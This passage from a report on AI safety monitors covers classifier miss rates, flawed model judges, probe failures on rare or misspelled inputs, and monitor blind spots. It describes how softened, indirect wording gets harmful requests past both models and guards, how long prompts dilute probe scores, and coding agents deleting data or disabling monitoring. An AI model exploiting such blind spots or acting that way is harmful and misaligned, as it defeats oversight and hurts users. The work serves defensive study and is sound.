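Two outside companies tested auto mode by attacking it. Apollo Research shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Across those attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in material it read, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with all checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models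 was 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop. In a 2026 post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the hijacking result but accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, but Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its *Choose a permission mode* lists manual approval as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. This advice fits the August results only if these reviewers judge commands better than the testers did. Someone who reads a single important command, knows which systems it affects and has time to think may well do so, but none of these tests measured how often such a person catches a dangerous command.

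Even careful experts may not judge an AI independently if they work alongside it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts carry out a statistical analysis with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. But if an expert reads an AI's reasoning before judging its behaviour, a monitor's agreement with that expert may partly be agreement with the AI. It is safer to show the expert what Claude Code's classifier sees, which is the request and the action without the explanation.

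### Model judges on hard cases

Many safety monitors learn from another model's labels, and that model can be wrong too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits four judges from the research literature: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The team suspected that such judges fail on material unlike what they were validated on. Attacks can distort a model's output, models vary in how they phrase things, and some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than explicit violence.

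The team put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automatically searching for a prompt that works. Another judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had marked as harmful. They scored each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team rechecked 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

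On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges averaged only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and on up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, since JailJudge's AUROC on the Llama responses was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

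The judges also tended to be wrong on the same responses. One was right on 54% of responses overall, but on only 17% of those that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the second figure would also have been near 54%. For some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, so a majority vote would have been wrong too.

The judges scored near chance on a sample that screening had made harder, so they may do better across everything an attacked model writes. The screening removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept many harmless responses that had already fooled a similar classifier. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses, or 22%, were harmful by the human labels (the paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the wrong way round). Suppose that a judge is right on 99% of easy responses and 54% of hard ones, and that nine responses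 in ten are easy. Its overall accuracy is then 94.5%, which would look reassuring in an ordinary validation. A judge with a stricter definition of harm would also score lower, because the labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work.

All four judges are fine-tuned classifiers, and one of them, Llama Guard 3, was the teacher for the small guards described earlier. A frontier model reasoning at length may do much better, but it still needs the right information. Yang and colleagues gave nine recent models, one of them in two settings, the same 227 recorded actions, and the miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. The average miss rate across all ten configurations fell from 58% to 9% when the requests stated the rules, and to 2% when the models could also read what the tools had returned. Giving the models the tool output without the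 rules did not help.

### What agreement with a faulty judge is worth

A monitor's error rate can differ from its judge's by at most the rate at which the two disagree, so a monitor that closely agrees with a bad judge must also be bad. The August testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so a monitor that disagreed with them on only 1% of those commands would miss at least 85%. Any classifier that caught 89% of those commands had to disagree with the testers on at least 75% of them.

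A judge's false alarms cause a different problem, because they can make an accurate monitor score worse than one that copies the judge's mistakes. In a hypothetical service with a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, suppose the judge catches 900 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is 9,990. A perfect monitor would flag exactly the 1,000 harmful exchanges. Scored against the judge, it would match only 900 of 10,890 flags, for an apparent recall of 8%, while a monitor that copied all the judge's mistakes would score 100%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a reversal of this kind in one comparison of attack methods, where the method the judge rated most successful was the least successful after the team corrected for false alarms.

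High agreement between a monitor and its judge is good evidence of the monitor's accuracy only on classes of input where someone has checked the judge. The check can be small. A careful expert, given the same rules and facts a well-informed user would have, labels a sample from each high-stakes class, and the developer repeats this as the judge and the traffic change. Without this check, high agreement means only that the monitor can replace the judge at lower cost while repeating most of the judge's mistakes.

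## Rare and unfamiliar inputs

Checking the judge on every class of input is expensive, so it would help to know in advance where a monitor's excess error is likely to be high. The usual answer is rare inputs, which can mean inputs that make up a small share of the traffic a monitor processes in use or a small share of its training data. Requests for help with biological weapons are very rare in traffic, yet they made up half of the prompts that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used for training. Misspelled messages are often common in traffic but missing from the training data.

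Rarity in the training data could cause a monitor to make errors. How often a kind of input arrives in traffic doesn't affect the monitor's verdict on it, but errors are harder to find on inputs that seldom arrive.

### The argument from rarity

The argument that errors gather in dangerous inputs has three premises:

1. Training fits a monitor best to the kinds of input for which it has many labelled examples.
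2. Dangerous inputs are scarce among those examples.
3. The scarcer the examples of a kind of input, the more often the monitor disagrees with its judge on it.

The first premise nearly follows from how training works, since training minimizes average loss and rare kinds of input contribute little to that average. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse probes on 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so those attacks counted for about 1.3% of the average. Developers can give rare kinds of input extra weight, as Cruz Filho and colleagues did, but only if they have thought of those kinds and have some examples of them.

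Developers can write as many harmful examples as they like, so the second premise is often false as stated. The Gemini training set, for example, contains 1,928 short attacks and only 1,206 harmless prompts. But a set that balances harmful and harmless examples can still cover some kinds of harm much better than others. The Gemini set contains no jailbreaks and no attacks buried in very long documents. A weaker version of the premise is therefore still true, that some kinds of dangerous input are scarce or absent.

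Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether balance is enough. He collected 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models it fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

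Balancing the training data did not close this gap. Fomin's probes already gave malicious and benign prompts equal total weight, and balancing them within each dataset as well changed average accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.0 points. Giving more weight to small datasets or scarce kinds of attack lowered it slightly. One dataset is half malicious and half benign, and a probe trained on part of it classified 94.5% of its official test prompts correctly, compared with 69.1% for a probe that had seen none of it.

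The gap may arise because the probes learned to recognize datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets (after Fomin merged two similar ones) are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can label their prompts correctly by recognizing the formatting. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the ones he identified barely changed the results, and the gap also appears in datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts.

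### Distillation and small classes

Early evidence for the third premise comes from image classifiers. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared students trained on a teacher's predictions, a method called distillation, with identical students trained only on the ordinary labels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, distillation raised one student's average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on the ten worst categories by 2.6 points. Accuracy on the ten worst categories also fell in the other five teacher–student pairings the team tried.

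The team tested whether scarcity was responsible by removing training images from CIFAR-100 until the most common category had 100 times as many as the rarest. On the full dataset, distillation had improved both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst category. On the reduced dataset, it raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the worst category by 1.5 points.

The explanation lies in what the student is trained to match. Its loss on one image is

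(1 − α) × ℓ(y) + α × Σ p(k) ℓ(k),

where y is the true category, p(k) is the teacher's probability for category k, and ℓ(k) is the student's penalty if k is treated as the right answer. When the teacher puts a probability of 0.8 on a wrong category, the second term pulls the student towards that category, and only the first term pulls it back. A monitor that learns solely from its judge's labels has α = 1, so nothing pulls it back.

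Lukasik and colleagues sorted the categories of the thinned dataset into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong category a higher probability than the right one. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups, and this excess error came from mistakes beyond those it copied from the teacher.

But when the team removed examples from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, distillation improved the worst class by 4.4 points. The team concluded that rarity alone does not predict whether distillation will hurt a class, since a model can learn some classes from only a few examples.

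Later work found ways to protect small classes. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the average loss with the loss on whichever class was doing worst, for the teacher, the student or both. The resulting students did better on the worst class than both the teacher and students trained with other methods. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) reports gains in overall and rare-class accuracy from a method designed for teachers trained on unbalanced data. Both approaches require the developer to know the classes, which is a problem when the dangerous class is a kind of attack nobody has seen yet.

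### Leaving out topics and formats

Nobody seems to have repeated the *Teacher's pet* comparison on language-model safety monitors. The closest tests remove a kind of input from a monitor's training data and measure how much worse the monitor performs.

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) deleted every example of four randomly chosen topics from a standard training set, then retrained their 86-million-parameter classifier on the rest.

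| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three topics were unaffected or nearly so. If the test prompts on each topic were all harmful, recall on copyright fell from about 77% to 45%. A likely reason for the difference is that violent and fraudulent requests resemble other harmful requests that stayed in the training set, while a request for the text of a novel looks like an ordinary request for text. If so, a missing topic matters only when the monitor can't learn to flag it from other training examples.

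Fomin's results are similar. When he held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, but accuracy on jailbreaks fell by only one point. The underlying model also made a large difference. On one dataset of indirect injections (instructions planted in material that an agent reads) that was held out of training, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of attacks and a probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Both probes were trained on the same prompts, so a scarcity of training examples can't explain the difference. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar spread, with probes that were right on more than 98% of familiar inputs losing between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones.

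A monitor can also fail on a familiar harm in an unfamiliar format. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to classify prompts and responses, and tested it on records of agents' actions and on custom policies it had to apply. They then had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 ordinary safety cases as a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents' actions, and trained the guard on all the versions. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on the three unfamiliar tests and fell by 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and responses. On one test the gain was 60.5 points, so the original guard can't have scored above 39.5. A thousand cases would be too few to teach a model what harm is, so the original guard had probably learned enough about harm but could not apply it in the new formats.

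The guards that Pham and colleagues tested also gave confidence scores that were too high or too low. For every public guard, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format. A developer who relies on low confidence to identify unfamiliar inputs may therefore miss them.

Training one small model on examples of every threat may create new problems. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories of harm. They found that different threats need different boundaries between harmful and harmless content, and that a single model struggles to fit them all at once.

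None of these results measures excess error yet, because an input that is unfamiliar to the monitor may also be hard for the judge. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge the prompts directly and compared its verdicts with those of the probe on the same model, at similar false-positive rates. On direct harmful requests, the model caught 86% and the probe 65%, an excess error of 21 points. On indirect injections, the model caught 7% and the probe 53%, an excess error of −46 points, even though the probe had never seen those datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model is a weak judge, and its performance depended heavily on its instructions. It caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections across four versions of the instructions, and with the version that caught the most, it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

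### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues published the most detailed comparison by type of input in January 2026. The task was to detect prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that asked for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

The team trained its probes on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds using only short prompts. It then tested the probes on nine types of input, some of which had no counterpart in training. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions. The long-context attacks hide a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. The known jailbreaks are short attacks modified with published tricks, such as adding a particular string of characters. For automated red-teaming, Gemini 2.5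 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story, and another model checked that the response was still harmful.

Each probe scores every token and then combines the scores. The simplest, the mean linear probe, takes the plain average of linear scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that also depend on the activations. The probe the team selected for further study computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Flash was the more expensive reviewer here because it received a written prompt and returned a verdict.

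| Type of input | In training? | Flash | Selected probe | Excess error (points) | Mean linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 8.58% | 8.58% | 0 | 13.69% |
| Long-context attacks | No | 6.06% | 3.03% | −3.0 | 99.13% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 41 examples | 13.51% | 26.25% | +12.7 | 63.32% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 8.74% | 2.41% | −6.3 | 70.48% |
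| Automated red-teaming | No | 20.65% | 42.46% | +21.8 | 47.56% |
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 0.3% | 0.7% | +0.4 | 1.05% |
| Short security questions | Yes | 14.09% | 6.71% | −7.4 | 11.41% |
| Long coding prompts | No | 0.7% | 1.23% | +0.5 | 0.5% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | Yes | 19.67% | 11.48% | −8.2 | 8.20% |

The selected probe's excess error on attacks does not follow the number of training examples. It is zero for short attacks, which had by far the most examples. Of the three attack types with no examples, the probe did better than Flash on two and much worse on the third. This may be because the published jailbreak tricks mostly leave the harmful request in the text, where the probe can still detect it. In a story or a gradually escalating conversation, no single passage may look harmful, so a probe that reads ten tokens at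 a time can miss the overall meaning.

The design of the probe mattered more than scarcity on long prompts. Imagine a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the average length of the harmless long prompts, in which 100 tokens form a harmful request. Suppose that each harmful token scores 20 and every other token scores −0.1. The mean is

(100 × 20 − 899,900 × 0.1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.1,

which counts as harmless. With only 100 ordinary tokens around the same request, the mean would be about 10. The highest window average is 20 in both cases. The plain attention probe also suffered on long prompts, missing 88% of the attacks, although it did as well as the selected probe on known jailbreaks.

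Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a stray high score. Two of the other probes that used maxima missed no long-context attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long-context attacks, but training cost 22 times as much, and the probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of the red-teaming prompts.

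Some differences between the selected probe and Flash are better established than others. The percentages are consistent with the probe missing seven of 231 long-context attacks and Flash missing 14, so the probe's advantage there could be chance. The probe missed 68 of 259 multi-turn attacks and Flash missed 35; on red-teaming, the probe missed 183 of 431 and Flash missed 89. Chance is unlikely to explain either of these gaps. The jailbreak set has 17,108 prompts, but they are all variants of the same few hundred attacks.

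Part of the multi-turn gap may come from the choice of threshold. Flash caught more multi-turn attacks than the probe, but it also flagged more harmless security conversations (12 of 61, compared with the probe's seven). Without results at other thresholds, it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if both raised the same number of false alarms.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model than Flash, raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks of every type, including 34% of the red-teaming prompts. The probe's error rate on red-teaming prompts is 8.6 points higher than Pro's, compared with 21.8 points higher than Flash's. On short attacks, it is 7.4 points lower than Pro's. A newer model might outperform both Flash and Pro, and the probe would then compare less favorably.

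The team chose the selected probe after seeing the test results, which probably inflates its results slightly compared with those of the other probes. The team also tuned its training settings for larger probes. On a separate group of public datasets, its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while earlier researchers had reached 0.944 with a similar method. Better training might therefore improve the last column of the table, but it would not remove the dilution in long prompts.

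An overall score shows almost none of this. The team's main measure is a weighted average of the errors, and false alarms in ordinary traffic count the most. Flash scored 2.04%. The selected probe scored 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using Flash only for cases where the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Ordinary typing errors

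Even common inputs, such as messages with typing errors, can be unfamiliar to a monitor. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) cite an earlier estimate in *Latent Undertow* that more than 40% of real messages to language models contain typos or grammatical slips. They trained probes on clean text from 29 public datasets and then added errors to the test messages. In the main test, they changed about three characters per message, mostly near the end, for example by replacing a question mark with a full stop or a letter in the last word with its neighbour on the keyboard.

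At a 1% false-positive rate, a linear probe that read only the last token of each message caught 97.4% of malicious messages without errors and 85.4% of those with errors. Its miss rate rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%, while its AUROC fell by only about half a point.

The spelling errors rarely changed how language models interpreted the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared three models' responses to clean and misspelled prompts, and judged that the model had interpreted both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. The team did not measure a judge's recall, but a judge that reads the text would probably have lost much less recall than the probe did. Most of the probe's extra misses would then be excess error.

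How much a typo harms a probe depends on which tokens the probe reads. A typo rotates the activation vector at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, without much changing its length. About ten tokens later, the effect is below 15% of its original size. A probe that reads a single token near the typo gets the full effect, and making that probe larger did not help. Probes that combine many tokens lost almost no performance in this test.

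They did worse in a second test, in which the team put a typo in every other word. That is far more typos than most people would make, but they changed which design was best.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | Change in recall, errors near the end (points) | Change in recall, typos throughout (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last one | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, averaged | Last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network, averaged | All | −0.3 | −16.8 |
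| Attention | All | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum | All | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The averaged network's performance dropped least in the first test and most in the second. Averaging smooths out a disturbance at one point in a message but not one that affects the whole message, whereas attention and maximum probes can rely on the tokens that still give a clear signal. These results come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the mix of errors does not match any measured population of users.

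Training the single-token probe on misspelled messages raised its recall on them from 85.4% to 93.8%. A simpler change raised recall on these messages to 98.7%. The team added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activations at the end of it, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. They then discarded the passage so that it didn't affect the model's answer.

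The wording of the added passage matters too. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) found that asking the model to classify the message improved AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about four points, with the largest gains where the probe had been weakest. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", which suggests that asking the model to classify at all made its activations easier to separate.

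Unfamiliar datasets remain a much bigger problem than typos. David and colleagues held out whole datasets and measured the single-token probe's recall on clean messages at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall averaged 38.9% across the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign messages, and the added passage raised it only to 47.2%.

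## High-stakes inputs

An input is high-stakes if serious harm would follow from a monitor missing it, whether such inputs are common or rare. How often a kind of input appears in the training data is a poor guide to that harm. Most monitors, unlike McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations, don't estimate the stakes, so the developer has to account for them when counting errors.

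### Counting the cost of errors

The cost-weighted error of a monitor is

cost = Σ nₖ × mₖ × cₖ + F × c₀.

The sum runs over classes of harmful input. For class k, nₖ is the number of inputs, mₖ is the share the monitor misses, and cₖ is the harm from each miss. F is the number of false alarms, and c₀ is the harm from each false alarm.

In the invented example below, a service receives 990 requests for help with petty scams and ten for help with weapons. Missing a scam request counts as 1 unit of harm, and missing a weapons request counts as 1,000. The two monitors raise the same number of false alarms, so false alarms don't affect the comparison.

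| | Scams missed | Weapons requests missed | Recall | Cost of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 50 | 5 | 94.5% | 5,050 |
| Monitor B | 199 | 1 | 80% | 1,199 |

Monitor A has much better recall but allows over four times as much harm as monitor B. Nobody knows how much harm a missed weapons request causes, but the comparison doesn't need an exact figure. If it causes c units of harm, monitor B allows less harm whenever 199 + c is less than 50 + 5c, which is true for any c above about 37.

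A developer can calculate the loss from replacing the judge by using the monitor's excess error instead of its miss rate. Each class of inputs then contributes to the loss in proportion to its size, the monitor's excess error on it and the harm from one miss.

The formula still penalizes misses that do no harm. If the monitored model refuses a request, it matters little whether the monitor also flags it. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. A monitor that catches those 90 and misses the other ten has a recall of 90% but prevents nothing. Similarly, missing an agent's harmful action matters little if the agent would not have carried it out. The agent had already proposed all the actions that Claude Code's auto mode missed, so it would have carried them out.

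Flags on refused requests can help identify a user who keeps trying, and OpenAI reviews some accounts on that basis. But the direct harm comes from inputs that the monitor misses and the model answers. A developer has to count how often both happen on the same input, because multiplying the miss rate by the share of requests answered underestimates this if the monitor tends to miss the requests that the model tends to answer.

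### Recall on the requests a model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested whether monitors have this tendency. It took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared each at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies its aim, for instance by using a story or a hypothetical. The direct version names the act in neutral words, and the blunt version spells out the harm. For example, the indirect version of a request for a way to rob an old woman asks how a character in a story might take advantage of an elderly neighbour.

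Karne kept each original at the level that matched its wording, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two versions. Two Claude models checked that all three made the same request. Two people also checked 100 of these sets, and one agreed for 97 of them and the other for all 100.

The monitored model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, received each version eight times, and a request counted as answered if at least one response gave the requested help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct and 340 when it was indirect.

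Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344, both rated at least one answer harmful. So in most cases Gemma gave the help it had refused.

Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were guards that read the text: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. Two were probes on Gemma's activations. The last, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

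| Monitor | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, indirect | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | Ratio | Leaks (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
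| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

The two recall columns and their ratio are for indirect wording. A leak is one of the 344 requests that the monitor missed at a level where Gemma answered.

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones at all three levels. With indirect wording, the catch rate for refused requests was 1.1 to 6.4 times the rate for answered ones, depending on the monitor. The attention probe missed 55% of all the indirect requests. It missed about 265 of the 340 that Gemma answered, compared with about 187 if its misses had been spread evenly across refused and answered requests.

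The refused and answered requests at each level are different, so the refused ones might be more harmful. Karne checked this by splitting the text guards' results into eight kinds of harm. The combined ratio stayed above one for every kind, from 1.13 to 1.88, although severity could still vary within each. The flag rates avoid this problem because they compare the same 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of them when they were worded bluntly and only 15% when they were worded indirectly.

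The results were similar when Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. Qwen refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly, and even the best text guard let 195 of these through.

All seven monitors evaluated only the request. A monitor that also evaluates the model's answer might do better, since the answer to a vague question can be explicit.

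### Whether the largest guard escapes

The largest of the seven monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard (about 120 billion parameters), caught the requests that Gemma refused and those it answered at similar rates only when the wording was indirect. The ratio of the two rates was then 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.3), but the monitor still missed 45% of the answered requests. With direct wording, it caught 78% of refused requests and 39% of answered ones, a ratio of 2.0. With blunt wording, the figures were 77% and 42%, though Gemma answered only 12 of those requests.

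Chance also affected its verdicts, 17% to 25% of which changed between runs. Its scores were so close to 1 that the threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of 1. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

Because gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a policy, it is the closest in the study to an expensive judge, and comparing the attention probe with it gives a rough estimate of the probe's excess error. With indirect wording, the probe's excess error was −8 percentage points on refused requests and +33 points on answered ones. The overall figure for indirect requests, 14 points, understates how badly the probe did on the answered requests, which were the ones that mattered. This high excess error depended on the wording, since with direct wording the probe did better than gpt-oss-safeguard on both groups, catching 97% of refused requests and 68% of answered ones.

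A frontier model or a human expert would set a higher standard, but the study doesn't measure how well either would do. The Claude models that checked the rewrites saw each one beside the original request, so they might not have recognized the indirect version without it.

### Looser thresholds and stacked monitors

One response is to flag more requests. Karne raised the permitted false-positive rate from 1% to 10%, but with indirect wording every monitor still caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Llama Guard 3 leaked 272 of the 344 even at the higher rate, while WildGuard's leaks fell from 177 to 39. A looser threshold can therefore prevent much of the harm if the developer can tolerate ten times as many false alarms, though monitors will still catch answered requests less often than refused ones.

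Another response is to run several monitors in the hope that one catches what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs, flagging a request if either monitor did. At the monitors' usual thresholds, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, leaked 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. However, the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone leaked 116 requests when set to flag harmless prompts at that same rate.

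Karne then tightened the thresholds until each pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless prompts. The best pair let through 163 requests, more than the best single monitor. When Karne instead averaged the two monitors' rankings, only one pair beat the best single monitor, letting through 133 requests. A stack of all seven monitors let through 184.

Karne attributes the pairs' poor results to a blind spot the monitors share. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than independent errors would predict, but the difference was usually small. With independent errors, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard would have leaked 149 requests together instead of 163, only slightly fewer than the 153 from one monitor. The pairs seem to do poorly mostly because the two monitors share a false-alarm budget, so each needs a stricter threshold and catches less. The common weakness is clearer in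 the single monitors' results, where every one leaked at least 44% of the same 344 requests.

### Wording inside the models

Karne also looked for the cause in the models' activations. Subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts gives a "harm direction". A request's position along that direction is its harm reading, measured in standard deviations of harmless traffic.

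Gemma's average harm reading for refused requests rose from 3.1 with indirect wording to 4.9 with blunt wording, while for answered requests it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5. Latent Guard sets its threshold for this reading at 2.1, between the two groups. Across the 344 requests, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the softest version that Gemma answered. Softer wording therefore lowers the reading associated with refusal, which gives a monitor built on that reading the same wrong signal as Gemma.

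Qwen3Guard, whose only input is the text, has a similar weakness. Its own harm reading for the 344 requests fell by 2.1 standard deviations when the wording was softer.

To test whether wording could change the guard's verdict, Karne measured the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations between indirect and blunt versions of a request. Karne then added this shift to the activations for other indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. Without the shift, the guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Adding half the shift raised this to 91%, and adding all of it raised it to 100%. Shifts of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

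Much of the effect remained after Karne removed the part of the shift along the harm direction, and the remaining shift still raised the flag rate to 85%. A shift learned entirely from harmless requests raised it to 96%, so the guard seems to treat bluntness as a sign of harm. However, the test covers only one guard, and the directions Karne left in may also carry information about harm. Karne says only that the result is consistent with the explanation.

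### Retraining a guard, and the false alarms it causes

Different training data might correct a guard that has learned to rely on wording. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. After each retraining, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts, so the added false alarms appear mainly on unusual kinds of harmless text.

| Training data | Recall, answered requests | Leaks | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, violent words | Recall, 24 other test sets |
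|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 78% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 57% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 0% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 6% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, with extra safeguards against false alarms | 88% | 8% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The column for violent words covers 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. For the second and third rows, the training data also included ordinary harmless prompts.

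Training on harmful requests in all three wordings almost eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Nearly all the indirectly worded training examples were harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings reduced the false-positive rate to 1.1% and kept most of the recall.

False alarms on violent words were harder to remove. The version in the last row was also trained on harmless requests containing such words, with a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text. This halved the false alarm rate to 4.8%, which is still 12 times the original rate. Recall also fell from 36% to 23% on a group of outside tests that use persuasion to get harmful answers.

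A more common remedy for false alarms is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of these to the training data for the version trained on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, and average recall on the other test sets fell from 55% back to 44%. Adding the same prompts to the training data for the version trained on original wording reduced recall on answered requests from 42% to 4%. The added prompts were mostly indirect questions about sensitive subjects, so the guard appears to have learned to classify indirect wording as safe.

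Retraining still raised recall more than a looser threshold could. Without retraining, Qwen3Guard reached only 68% recall on answered requests, even when Karne allowed it to flag 10% of ordinary prompts. The main uncertainty is how well the improvement carries over to real requests, because the same method produced the softened requests for both training and testing. Better results on outside test sets suggest that some of the improvement carries over.

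The study leaves out some of the requests where a miss would do the most harm. Karne excluded 29 requests, most of them about biology, that the model that wrote the different versions refused.

### Severe misbehaviour by coding agents

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads transcripts from coding agents working inside the company and rates the severity of each from 0 to 4. People mainly review those rated 3 or 4. OpenAI has tested the monitor on cases that people had rated for severity. Its later card for GPT-5.6 defines severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, and severity 4 as behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The later card also warns that its levels are not directly comparable with those in earlier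 cards.

On two synthetic tests, the GPT-5.5 monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of the misbehaviour. The results on real transcripts were more mixed.

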